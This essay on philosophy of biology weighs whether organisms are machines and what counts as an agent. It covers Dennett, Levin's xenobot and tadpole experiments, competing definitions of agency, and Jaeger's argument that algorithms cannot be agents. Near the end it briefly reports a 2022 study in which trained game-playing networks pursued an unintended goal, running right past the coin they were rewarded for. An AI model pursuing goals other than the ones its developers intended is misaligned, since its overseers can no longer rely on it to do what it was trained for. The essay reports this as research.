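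*Machine, organism and language* concludes that the histories of the ideas of machine and organism cannot be fully separated. The cyberneticists took the idea of self-regulation from physiology as well as from engineering. Engineers modelled a common type of image-recognition network on the layers of the brain's visual cortex, and neuroscientists now use such networks as models of the cortex. The clock stood for restlessness as well as rigid routine. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz pointed out that the German word for a clock's balance is *Unruhe*, "restlessness", and thought our bodies were restless in the same way. According to *Vitalism as Pathos*, people now tend to liken machines to animals more than animals to machines, partly because engineers work with soft materials and membranes.

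This history counts against the idea that "machine" has one settled meaning, but it doesn't show that organisms and machines are alike. People once called whales fish, and when the meaning of "fish" changed, whales remained as different from herring as before.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Levin's account of such words builds on Dennett, the philosopher who described biology as reverse engineering. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, you could take the physical stance and calculate the move from the voltages in the computer's circuits. You could take the design stance, in which you study the program and assume that it will run as written. Or you could take the intentional stance, in which you treat a system as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act sensibly on them.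 Here you would suppose that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, look for the best move, and predict that one. This is often the only practical way to predict the moves of a good chess program.

But one can take this stance towards anything. Dennett imagined someone claiming that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The claim correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. The stance has to help us predict something that we couldn't predict as easily without it.

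Dennett thought that if we can reliably predict a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs, there is nothing further to find out about whether it really has them. He still held that beliefs correspond to real patterns in behavior, which exist whether or not an observer notices them. To illustrate this, he imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. If they saw only particles, they would miss the fact that he could have ordered the same shares by phone or by letter, with completely different body movements but the same effect on the market.

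Dennett and Levin's essay *Cognition all the way down* (2020) describes cells and tissues as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones". Levin and Watson develop the idea in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025), arguing that what happens between an organism's genes and its finished body is problem-solving and not merely complicated chemistry. They want to combine this view with the methods of modern machine science, and they reject both a biology without minds and a sharp division between minds and machines.

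### From rewiring to persuasion

Levin is interested in changing what a system does as well as predicting it. Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay from 2025, calls terms such as "machine" proposed protocols for interacting with a system. He arranges systems along what he calls a spectrum of persuadability, with four examples:

- **A mechanical clock.** To change what it does, you have to alter its parts.
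- **A thermostat.** You can leave the parts alone and change the set point.
- **A dog.** You can train it with rewards, without knowing which of its neurons change as a result.
- **A person.** You can give them a reason, and they may change their own goals.

Bongard and Levin illustrate the same idea with the effort needed to get something across a room. To move a 200-kilogram block of aluminium, you have to push it. A 200-kilogram robot may need only a signal. With a person, you can explain why they should cross the room next Tuesday if it rains. The further along the scale a system is, the more of the work it does itself, so Bongard and Levin suggest comparing the effort put in with the resulting change in behaviour.

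That measure is not enough by itself. A light touch sets off a mousetrap, but a mousetrap is far from a dog on the scale. The dog's position seems to depend more on how many different things a trainer can get it to do by signals alone.

A single scale is probably not enough, either. Aspartate steers *E. coli* without anyone altering its parts, so the bacterium responds to signals. But Alon and colleagues had to engineer the cells to change their resting rate of tumbling. A bacterium's set point is therefore harder to change than a thermostat's, even though the bacterium is far more complicated and does much more for itself.

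Levin thinks the right tools depend on the task as well as the system. For example, a surgeon mending a broken hip should treat the body as a mechanical device, but a psychotherapist treating the same patient shouldn't. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, he observes that he offends mechanists by bringing goals into molecular biology, and offends their opponents by talking of software and reprogramming.

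### Experiments with frogs and flatworms

Levin says the tools have to be shown to work in the laboratory. The best-known experiments began with *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), by Sam Kriegman and colleagues, including Bongard and Levin. They gave an evolutionary algorithm two simulated building blocks, passive skin cells and contracting heart muscle cells, and had it search for the shapes that would travel fastest. They then used microsurgery to build some of the winning designs from cells of *Xenopus laevis* frog embryos. These xenobots, as they called them, were less than a millimetre wide. They crawled for about a week on the energy stored in their cells, but failed when turned upside down.

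The xenobots had ordinary frog DNA and no neurons, so their movement came from their shape and the arrangement of their tissues. Bongard and Levin call this reprogramming an organism by changing its hardware. The experiment is striking evidence that frog cells can form something very unlike a frog. But the team chose the shapes with a physical simulation and did not need to assume that a xenobot wanted to move. The experiment therefore supports the machine metaphor, if it supports any.

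In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman and colleagues worked with balls of about 3,000 frog cells that swim with tiny beating hairs. They put a dozen balls in a dish with some 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into piles, and piles of at least about 50 cells could develop into new swimmers. These could push together piles of their own if the team supplied more cells. The process ran for at most two rounds with ball-shaped parents and up to four with C-shaped parents, a design found using an evolutionary algorithm.

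The xenobots could have gathered cells into piles without trying to reproduce, just as a snowplough leaves piles of snow behind it. The C shape presumably helped because it gathers loose cells better than a ball does. The simulation that found the shape made a successful prediction by modelling moving bodies and sticky cells, without including a desire for offspring.

Experiments on tadpoles' faces provide better evidence for goals. Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disturbed the development of *Xenopus* embryos to produce tadpoles with deformed faces, then tracked the shapes and positions of the facial structures as the animals grew (*Normalized shape and location of perturbed craniofacial structures in the Xenopus tadpole*, 2012). Over the first few months, the jaws and the arches that support the gills became more normal in both shape and position. The misplaced structures reached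 these positions by moving in ways that differed significantly from normal development.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jaw normally moves 2 millimetres forward, and that one tadpole's jaw starts 1 millimetre too far left. If the tissue carries out a fixed series of movements, the jaw will move 2 millimetres forward and still be too far left. If the tissue is heading for a particular arrangement, the jaw will also move right. The second prediction is much closer to what the team saw. The study tested only some of the ways a face can go wrong, though, so Bongard and Levin overstate the result when they say that the organs reach their target whatever their starting positions.

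So a description in terms of goals predicted something that one mechanistic description, the fixed series of movements, did not. However, a description of a mechanism that measures and corrects errors predicts the same thing. Vandenberg and colleagues proposed such a mechanism, in which each structure detects where it is relative to its neighbours. In 2019 Kaylinnette Pinet and colleagues found that the correction involves remodelling of cartilage and higher activity in genes for enzymes that break down tissue. The goal description was a heuristic success, in the sense used earlier, because it helped researchers know what kind of mechanism to look for before anyone knew the details.

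When a flatworm is cut into pieces, each piece can regrow a whole body. Bongard and Levin similarly describe a pattern of voltages across the worm's cells as a memory of the body to regrow, and one that experimenters can rewrite without changing the worm's genes. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues briefly exposed pieces of worm to a chemical that blocks the channels between cells. About a quarter grew a head at each end. Most of the others grew into worms that looked normal, but when the team cut these worms again in plain water, about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads.

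Nobody would have expected this from the normal worms' anatomy or DNA alone. The idea of a stored target gave the team a reason to cut the worms again. But the target was evidently less clear than a thermostat's set point, since the same treatment led to one head in some pieces and two in others. A lasting change also does not require a goal, since a brief event can leave the lactose switch in *E. coli* on.

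None of these experiments compared a prediction based on goals with one from an equally detailed model of the mechanism. Levin could fairly reply that no such model existed for the tadpole's face, and that biologists may wait a long time for one. That is a good argument for using the language of goals in research, but it does not show that the tissue has goals.

### Useful to whom?

A false description can still be useful. Sailors have navigated for centuries by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, although no such sphere exists. Similarly, treating a tissue as having goals may help a biologist even if the tissue only behaves as if it had them, which is how some biologists view the agency of all organisms. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a related criticism of computational descriptions, arguing that observers assign them to a system. It quotes the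 philosopher Alfred Korzybski's warning that the map is not the territory.

Levin also appeals to Korzybski, but draws a very different lesson. He thinks "nothing is anything", meaning that no description captures all of a system. In his view, the organicist claim that life is fundamentally unlike machinery is also only a map. He argues that "molecular pathway" is as much a metaphor as "goal", and that both must be judged by their consequences in the laboratory. He denies that this makes all descriptions equally good, because some tools work on a given system and others fail.

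This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks mechanistic terms need no defence. But if training works on dogs and fails on clocks, some difference between them must explain it. *Machine-Likeness and Explanation by Decomposition* suggests that machines differ in being especially easy to explain by separating their parts. Levin accepts that his terms are partly about the system and partly about us. He also says he takes the existence of goals in cells so seriously that he has staked his laboratory's work on it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that "goal" doesn't describe what a cell is like. He would do better to follow Dennett's stockbroker argument and say that the pattern is really there in the cell.

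*Emergent Behavior in Animal-Inspired Robotics* says that if "machines" includes ones not yet invented, the claim that organisms are just machines is either false or empty. One could say the same of the scale, which gives everything from rocks to people some degree of mind. Levin compares his categories to the elements in the periodic table, which belong to one system but behave very differently. Temperature would be another good comparison, because everything has a temperature, but ice and steam have different ones.

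The comparison requires a procedure for placing things on the scale. A failure to train something may be the trainer's fault, and Levin warns that people who are sure rocks are inanimate will never look for memory in them. This is a reason to look, but he also needs a rule for when to stop, and Dennett's lectern example provides one. If treating a rock as a learner predicts nothing that its weight and chemistry don't predict more simply, the rock belongs at the far end of the scale with the clock until someone finds otherwise.

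Levin's argument from hybrids has a similar weakness. He asks whether a being made half of human cells and half of circuits would be alive or a machine, and says that people who insist on two categories can't answer. But they can call it a borderline case and still hold that the categories differ, just as dusk doesn't make day and night the same.

Perhaps none of the new machines has ends of its own. *Emergent Behavior in Animal-Inspired Robotics* holds that the purpose of machines "is only our purpose embodied in their operations". Levin largely agrees that the machines people have built so far are nothing like life, though he expects that to change soon. He asks why only evolution, a long process of trial and error, should be able to produce minds when engineers can use trial and error too. But Nicholson doesn't claim that only evolution can, since he accepts that a self-maintaining artefact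 would have purposes of its own.

Levin and Nicholson disagree most clearly over simple devices. Levin says you shouldn't hire a heating engineer who doesn't believe thermostats have tiny goals. On his scale, an engineer who turns the dial gives the thermostat a new goal, but for Nicholson the goal still belongs to the people in the room.

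## Agency: what biologists count as an agent, and why they disagree

Most biologists who use the word "agent" mean more than a device that returns to a set point, but they disagree about how much more. Some reserve the word for creatures that deliberate, while others apply it to every living cell. So even if Levin is right that a thermostat has a tiny goal, it isn't necessarily an agent.

### From inner causes to intentions

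In *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2024), the philosopher Samir Okasha sets out a range of meanings for "agent". In the weakest sense, an agent is anything whose activity has an internal cause, so a swimming bacterium is an agent but a drifting speck of dust is not. In the strongest sense, an agent acts because it has first formed an intention, like someone who decides to make coffee and then makes it. Okasha places two concepts from other fields in between. In economics, an agent chooses whatever best satisfies its preferences, and in artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that responds flexibly to its circumstances. He thinks the concept from artificial intelligence comes closest to what biologists mean when they say that organisms really are agents. But it fits an animal's immune cells as well as the animal itself, so it doesn't single out organisms.

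Okasha also separates the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they act as if they were. A biologist can assume that selection has given hares a good response to foxes, work out what a sensible hare would do, and check whether real hares do it. This method doesn't require hares to have reasons, but it does require an organism's traits to serve a common goal, as Okasha argued in an earlier book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). The *t* haplotype, a stretch of chromosome carried by some male mice, doesn't serve such a goal. It disables sperm that lack it and so reaches about nine-tenths of the males' offspring, but mice with two copies often die or are sterile. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a mouse is trying to achieve by carrying it.

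In *Is Life Just Different?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, Okasha says that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions. Biologists have always known that organisms are plastic, so anyone who thinks organisms are real agents has to say what agency adds beyond plasticity.

### Agents as systems that keep themselves going

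One answer builds on self-maintaining organisation. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions:

1. **Individuality.** The system's own activity marks it off from its surroundings, so an observer doesn't have to decide where it ends.
2. **Asymmetry.** The system regulates how it interacts with its surroundings. A gull gliding on an updraught gets its lift from the wind, but it sets the angle of its own wings.
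3. **Normativity.** The system regulates the interaction according to some norm, so it can succeed or fail. A person with a tremor moves her own hand, but the tremor doesn't succeed or fail at anything.

López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that this proposal, like Ashby's work, equates agency with robust goal-directedness, which makes it too permissive. This seems unfair to the proposal, because its individuality condition already rules out a thermostat.

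Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio gave a more detailed version in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). They call something a constraint if it channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction or a membrane keeps molecules together. An organism's constraints depend on one another for their production and repair, which they call closure of constraints. For them, agency is the work of the constraints that regulate the organism's exchanges with its surroundings. According to Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, their standard example is a swimming bacterium, whose flagella help maintain the cell by taking it to food. The goal of the swimming is to maintain the whole cell, and the norm is whatever the cell needs to exist.

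Fulda objects that many goals aren't matters of survival. An animal that fails to catch an insect has failed at something but usually lives. Moreno and Mossio could reply that catching insects in general keeps the animal alive, even if one insect doesn't. Fulda's other objection is harder to answer. Knowing that an activity keeps a system going doesn't tell us what the system would have done in different circumstances, which is what we want to know when we ask whether it was pursuing a goal.

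### Agents as systems that find another way

Denis Walsh's *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015) starts from what a system would have done if circumstances had been different. Fulda illustrates this with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left or right, the cheetah would have followed. Walsh uses three connected concepts to describe such behaviour. A goal is a state that a system tends to reach and keep despite disturbances. A repertoire is the range of responses it can use to do so. An affordance is anything about the system's situation that helps or hinders it in pursuing the goal. Glucose, for example, is the same chemical whether or not any bacteria are present, but it affords nourishment only to a creature that can digest it.

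Walsh defines these concepts through one another and does not say how an agent must be built. Fulda defends this by comparing agency to viscosity. Honey and milk consist of different molecules, yet physicists can describe how thickly each flows without mentioning molecules, and can explain separately how the molecules produce the flow. Fulda proposes that biologists combine the two accounts in the same way, using Walsh's concepts to recognise agents by their behaviour and closure of constraints to explain how matter can behave like that.

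It is sensible to recognise agents by their behaviour and explain the origin of their goals separately, but behaviour alone may count too many things as agents. A guided missile, for example, turns left when its target does. Fulda argues that missiles aren't agents because their designers gave them their goals, but an observer can't tell that from a missile's flight. Recognising an agent, as well as explaining it, therefore requires asking where its goals come from.

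Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Walsh proposed a shorter definition in 2022. They define agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. This covers growth as well as movement, so a plant that grows larger, thinner leaves in the shade exercises agency by this definition.

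López-Díaz and Gershenson want to separate four properties that other writers often run together:

- **Autonomy:** a system produces and maintains the constraints it needs, while taking in matter and energy.
- **Goal-directedness:** it steers its own course towards states in which it can survive.
- **Agency:** it regulates its dealings with its surroundings in the light of what may happen next, using a structure that it produces itself.
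- **Open-endedness:** it can change which features of the world matter to it, for instance by evolving a new sense.

In the organisms they mainly have in mind, each property builds on the ones before it. But they call the arrangement a partial order, not a ladder, because some systems have one property without the others and so can't be ranked against each other. For example, a virus reproduces without maintaining itself, and a machine may pursue a goal someone else gave it.

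### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to five systems. Some of the verdicts come from the people who proposed the definitions, and the rest follow from applying the definitions as written. The thermostat includes its heater, and the virus is a phage, which infects bacteria.

| What an agent needs | Thermostat | Hurricane | Virus | Swimming bacterium | Hare fleeing a fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
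| An internal cause | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| A prior intention | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Individuality, asymmetry and normativity | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closure of constraints, some regulating exchange | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A goal, a repertoire and affordances | Borderline | No | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Self-regulation that helps it persist | No | No | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
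| Anticipation by a structure it produces | No | No | No | Probably | Yes |

A hurricane's winds evaporate water from a warm sea, and the vapour releases heat as it condenses, which drives the winds. The hurricane therefore has an internal cause and helps to sustain itself. But when it passes over cold water it weakens, because it has no other response. It also builds no structure that channels its activity, as a membrane does.

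Walsh considers the thermostat a borderline agent because it holds a temperature despite disturbances but has only two responses, on and off. A building that also closed its blinds and started a second boiler when the first one failed would come closer to being an agent. Neither would be an agent under Sultan, Moczek and Walsh's definition, because a warm room does nothing to maintain the equipment.

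Viruses are the hardest case. Outside a cell, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) is inert, though some phages have a tail that works like a loaded spring and fires when its fibres attach to a suitable bacterium. The firing has an internal cause, but so does the snap of a mousetrap. After the phage lambda infects a bacterium, it either makes new phages and kills the cell, or inserts its DNA into the cell's DNA and lies dormant. Dormancy is more likely when several phages have infected the same cell, which tends to happen when uninfected cells are scarce. This looks like regulation in response to conditions, but the virus depends on the bacterium's enzymes and energy for all of it. Accounts of agency that require a system to produce its own constraints therefore exclude viruses. The science writer Philip Ball reports in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023) that Moreno denies viruses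 are agents for this reason.

Whether *E. coli* anticipates anything depends on how broadly "anticipate" is defined. The bacterium compares the present concentration of aspartate with that of a few seconds ago. Swimming on when the concentration has risen helps only because the next stretch of water usually resembles the last, so a record of the past serves as a forecast. The cell also makes the enzymes that keep this record. López-Díaz and Gershenson also expect an agent to be able to revise such a structure, and it is less clear that a single cell can.

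Quanta Magazine points out that the hare didn't have the goal of escaping this particular fox until the fox appeared. Its genes may make it cautious, but they don't specify whether to dart left or right. This shows that hares set themselves short-term goals in some sense, but not that they form intentions and then act on them, which Okasha's strongest sense of agency requires.

### Who swims?

People reach different verdicts about the same system because they define agency differently. How they describe the system also matters, because it affects which facts they think to consult. When *E. coli* swims towards aspartate, for example, the answer to who is acting changes with each description in the earlier sections.

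If the cell is carrying out a genetic program, then either the genes act and the cell is their vehicle, as Dawkins has it, or the programmed cell acts, as Mayr thought. If the cell is an information channel, nothing in it acts, because a channel only produces an output that depends on its input. The only agent in the laboratory is then the experimenter who chooses the doses. If the cell is a feedback loop, the best candidate is the wider loop that includes the cell's movement through the water, which the cyberneticists would have accepted. Someone who thinks a goal belongs to whoever fixed the set point will find no agent, because natural selection, which is not an agent, fixed it.

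If we treat the cell as a designed product, the agent is its designer. For an engineered strain, that is a company. A wild strain has no designer, so this description again gives us no agent. The cell itself is clearly the agent only when we describe it as a self-maintaining system, because its swimming then counts as bringing in the food it uses to make more flagella and enzymes.

All five descriptions fit the same records of runs and tumbles, so we can't choose between them by recording swimming cells. But they include different facts. A complete account of the cell as a channel, including its capacity, need not mention that the cell makes its own receptors. A reader of that account has no reason to call the cell an agent, because the account leaves out the fact on which Moreno and Mossio base their verdict.

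A cell makes its own receptors and a thermostat doesn't make its own sensor, whatever anyone calls them. People can choose whether making one's own parts should decide what counts as an agent, but they can argue openly about that choice once they know this difference, so the verdict need not be a matter of taste.

### The case against biological agency

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that evolutionary biologists should do without the concept. They take agency to be a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that all organisms supposedly have, with or without a nervous system. Their target is the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this capacity. Their argument has three main premises:

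1. In organisms without advanced minds, goal-directedness is nothing other than adaptation by natural selection.
2. Explaining behaviour by agency is circular, because the behaviour is the only evidence for the agency.
3. The concept has not led to experimental research, and shows no sign that it could.

They conclude that biologists can better explain the same phenomena as complex feedback mechanisms, working at several scales, that evolved by natural selection.

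In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball acknowledges that some supporters of agency have claimed it has no mechanistic explanation, but says that he and others have not. He sees agency as a phenomenon for mechanisms to explain, like melting. Heat breaking the bonds between water molecules explains why ice melts, but nobody gives up the concept of melting as a result.

**Is goal-directedness just adaptation?** Ball argues that selection explains why organisms have goals but not how they pursue them. Selection also explains why animals have eyes, but explaining vision still requires optics and nerves. If we know that chasing hares is adaptive for foxes, we can predict that foxes will chase them, but not when a tired fox will give up or which way the hare will turn.

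This is right, but DiFrisco and Gawne can accept most of it, since they also want mechanisms to explain the turn. They can still make the narrower claim that selection determines which outcomes count as goals. Organisational accounts have a different criterion, and a long-running experiment shows how the two can conflict. Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* growing since 1988 in a medium that contains citrate, which the species normally can't take in when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, cells in one population could. *E. coli* already had a protein that takes in citrate when there is no oxygen, and a mutation had switched it on in the presence of oxygen as well. Selection had never favoured the first such cell's ancestors for using the protein in oxygen, so on the selection view, taking in citrate there was not yet one of the cell's goals. On Moreno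 and Mossio's view it already was, because the citrate helped to maintain the cell. No measurement of the cell will settle which view is correct, so the premise that goal-directedness is adaptation is a proposal about how to define goals, and biologists are free to reject it.

**Is explanation by agency circular?** Saying that a cell swam up a gradient "because of its agency" is empty, like saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Ball concedes that it is fair to ask how we can identify a goal, especially one that an animal fails to reach. He answers that a fox's goal of catching a hare shows up in the decision-making circuits of its brain even if the hare escapes. *E. coli* has no brain, but Fulda's test also works for bacteria, because it checks whether an organism adjusts how it pursues the same goal when circumstances change.

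If *E. coli* swims in order to find food, one would expect it to devote more resources to swimming when food is poor. Bin Ni and colleagues reported in 2020 that it makes more of its swimming machinery when it grows on poorer carbon sources. The prediction could have failed, so attributing this goal to the cell is not circular. But anyone who thinks selection has adjusted the cell's use of resources to the likely benefit would make the same prediction. The charge of circularity therefore applies to agency as a general-purpose explanation but not to attributing particular goals, though this may not yield any predictions that selection doesn't.

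Sultan replies in Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne have misunderstood the proposal. She uses "agency" to mean a physical outcome of natural processes, without conscious desire or intention, and regards its existence as a testable hypothesis. She, Moczek and Walsh think the concept can fill gaps that a focus on genes has left in explanations of development, inheritance and new traits.

Female dung beetles of the genus *Onthophagus* bury a ball of dung with each egg, and the larva reworks the ball as it eats. In 2017 Daniel Schwab, Sofia Casasa and Moczek removed the changes that mothers and larvae make to this environment. This altered the beetles' growth and adult body proportions by different amounts in different species. The beetles evidently help to produce the conditions on which their own development depends, which fits the 2022 definition well. But the team carried out the work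 as a study of niche construction, the established term for organisms altering their own environments, and it makes equally good sense without the concept of biological agency.

Levin's experiments on tadpoles' faces are a better counterexample, because the idea that tissues move towards a target helped suggest what to look for. But they concern tissues, not the agency of whole organisms. Even writers sympathetic to the concept of agency acknowledge this gap. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell calls what the concept adds "a really key question", and Quanta Magazine accepts that no theory of agency can yet support a research programme. This is the strongest remaining objection, but it concerns the record so far, and biologists could answer it with results.

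DiFrisco and Gawne also suspect that describing organisms as agents implicitly attributes psychology to organisms without minds. They cite a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers saw triangles and a circle as characters chasing one another, and adapt the example to a phage and a bacterium. Ball answers that the viewers were right to detect agency but wrongly attributed it to the shapes instead of the film-makers, who had chosen the movements. He adds that a phage really does pursue bacteria, using feedback between sensing and movement.

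The example is unfortunate because a phage cannot swim or steer. Random jostling carries it until it bumps into a bacterium. Seeing this as a pursuit is the mistake DiFrisco and Gawne warn about. The example doesn't undermine Ball's general point, because *E. coli* does have sensors and motors, but it shows why biologists need tests that go beyond how a movement looks.

### Telling agency from routine

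In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez, Nicholson and colleagues try to distinguish agency from evolved routine. An amoeba that divides on reaching a certain size is doing something useful but has no choice, whereas a slime mould finding its way through a maze seems to have options. They list five properties of an agent: it maintains a boundary, maintains and repairs itself, explores and adapts to its surroundings, enters into relations with other agents, and can do things of its own accord that have no established connection with survival. The last property, which may include self-destructive behaviour, sets their account apart from the others. They leave open whether viruses are agents.

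Some researchers suggest looking for signs of agency by putting cells, or clusters of cells, in settings that their ancestors can't have met. If the cells cope, they can't be relying on a routine that evolved for that setting. One of their examples is work on cells in mazes. In 2020 Luke Tweedy and colleagues put amoebae in microscopic mazes filled with an attractant, which the amoebae break down as they move. In a dead end the attractant soon runs out, while in an open channel more of it diffuses in from beyond. The amoebae therefore create a gradient that points to the way out, and they often choose the correct path before reaching the fork.

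The rule "break down the attractant and move towards more of it" works in a laboratory maze as it does elsewhere, even though amoebae did not evolve in mazes. Tweedy's team could predict the cells' choices mathematically, and could arrange conditions that sent them the wrong way. Cells that succeed in a new setting may therefore still be following an old routine. The experiment is better evidence for Moreno's view that agents alter their surroundings as well as respond to them.

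Variation in behaviour is also hard to interpret. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives attached to a surface, can avoid an irritant in several ways. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena squirted plastic beads at individual cells. The cells tended to bend away or reverse the beating of their hairs before contracting, and to contract before letting go and swimming off. This is the kind of flexible repertoire Walsh describes. Yet once a cell had begun contracting, whether it contracted again or let go was about as predictable as a coin toss. Newman and colleagues want agency to be more than chance, but they admit that an apparently free choice may only reflect what the observer doesn't know.

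Anticipation can be a routine too. When an animal swallows *E. coli*, the bacteria first get warmer and later run short of oxygen. Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported in 2008 that warming alone makes the cells turn down genes they use for living with oxygen. When the researchers raised populations in conditions where warming no longer came before a loss of oxygen, the link weakened within 100 generations. The cells were predicting the loss of oxygen, but the population had learned to do so over generations of selection.

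López-Díaz and Gershenson accept DiFrisco and Gawne's demand for tests and propose several measurements. One concerns what they call interpreters, the parts that turn a signal into a response. For each interpreter *i*, let *W*(*i*) be its importance for survival. Let *P*(*i*) be 1 if the system itself makes or maintains the part and 0 if not, and let *F*(*i*) be 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the response and 0 if not. Their index is then

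SCI = Σ *W*(*i*)*P*(*i*)*F*(*i*) / Σ *W*(*i*).

*E. coli* makes its own receptors, enzymes and rings, so it should score close to 1. A thermostat scores 0, because a factory made its sensor and switch. A robot that could make its sensor but not its motor would score 0.3 if, say, the sensor had an importance of 3 and the motor 7.

A separate measurement is meant to detect anticipation. It has two parts. The first is how much an internal variable improves predictions of the system's future survival beyond what its present surroundings already allow. The second is how much the system's behaviour suffers when an experimenter disrupts that variable without doing other damage. Both figures have to be high, since a variable might predict behaviour without influencing it. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe these measures as preliminary and say that none is sufficient alone. The measures do make the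 theory testable, because the claim of agency would be weakened if disrupting the supposed anticipatory structure made no particular difference to behaviour.

Psychologists have long had a more direct test for animals that learn. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting pellets, these rats pressed less than rats whose illness had not followed the pellets. Apparently they had been pressing to get the pellets and no longer wanted them. The following year Adams found that rats with much longer training, 500 rewarded presses instead of 100, kept pressing out of habit even after the pellets had made them ill.

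*E. coli* resembles the rats with the habit when it swims towards methyl-aspartate, which doesn't feed it. Anyone who requires an agent to act for the sake of an outcome it currently values must therefore exclude both the bacterium and the overtrained rat, at least while the rat is pressing. Newman and colleagues would say that the rat is still an agent but isn't exercising its agency at that moment. They contrast this with a suggestion they attribute to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, that an organism stops being an agent whenever it isn't acting as one.

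## The argument that algorithms cannot be agents

Biologists and psychologists devised the tests above for living things. Two short arguments seem to settle the case of computers without any testing:

- Organisms are machines and have goals, so other machines can have goals too.
- Organisms are not machines, so machines cannot have goals.

Whether organisms are machines does not settle whether the machines we build could have goals. If organisms are machines, then some machines have goals, but extending this to other machines requires the premise that they could share whatever gives organisms their goals. Aeroplanes are machines and can fly, but that doesn't mean a dishwasher could. If organisms are not machines, machines could still have goals unless only organisms can, just as machines can fly although birds are not machines.

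One could rescue the argument by defining a machine as something that has only its maker's or user's purposes. Machines would then lack goals of their own by definition, but we would still have to establish whether a particular robot or program is a machine in this sense. Nicholson denies that organisms are machines but accepts that a self-maintaining artefact would have purposes of its own. To show that computers cannot be agents, one has to find something that agents need and computers can't have.

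### Three differences between organisms and algorithms

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks he has found it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, defines an algorithm as a sequence of precisely defined operations that reliably performs some computation. He includes programs that never stop, that run several operations at once or that choose some steps at random, so his argument covers programs that learn. It has three premises:

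1. Organisms make themselves and can therefore set their own goals. Algorithms depend on a computing environment and a target function, a formula that scores how well they are doing, and someone else provides both.
2. Organisms do not separate symbols from matter. Computer designers separate software from hardware as far as they can.
3. Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined and some may be impossible to define. Algorithms exist in a "small world", where every problem has a definite starting point, a definite target and a definite set of steps to search through.

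In his title, Jaeger says that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't be, and he writes that a language model will never set its own goals. Elsewhere he is more cautious, concluding that true artificial agency is extremely unlikely within the present algorithmic approach. He expects that if anyone ever creates a general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. So he agrees with Nicholson that an artefact could have goals, but he doesn't think a program could.

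### Goals that nobody set

People supply the target function. In reinforcement learning, for example, a programmer writes a rule for giving numerical rewards. The program tries out actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside".

But a trained network can end up pursuing something other than the goal its programmers chose. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks to play a video game in which a character earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team put it somewhere else, the character often ran past it to the end. The networks had acquired a disposition to run right, which nobody had specified, from rewards for reaching the coin.

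Jaeger could reply that running right isn't the network's own goal either, because it does nothing to keep the network in existence. That is true, but running past the coin serves neither the network nor its programmers, so purposes don't divide neatly into extrinsic and intrinsic. Trained networks therefore count against the claim that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, but not against the claim that those goals never serve the algorithm itself.

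*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) also claims that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from its own internal history. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are such a history. This seems right, since two networks with different training will answer the same question differently, just as two *E. coli* cells with different levels of methylation respond differently to the same dose of aspartate. Roli and colleagues could reply that they meant a history of self-production, but then the claim adds nothing to Jaeger's first premise.

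The self-production part of that premise is much stronger. A bacterium makes its own enzymes, whereas no current AI system makes its own chips. Jaeger treats self-production as the basis of what he calls natural agency, so on his account algorithms lack natural agency. This leaves open whether they have some other kind of agency.

### Software that can leave its hardware

To explain how organisms combine symbols and matter, Jaeger compares a cell with a Turing machine, an idealised computer in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape. DNA would be the tape, and the enzymes that read it would be the head. But the tape would then help to make the head, the circularity that Jacob noticed in the genetic program. Jaeger adds that the enzymes work only after folding into the right shape, and that this folding depends on conditions in the cell that the DNA doesn't specify. Computer designers,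 by contrast, make software depend as little as possible on physical details so that the same hardware can run any program.

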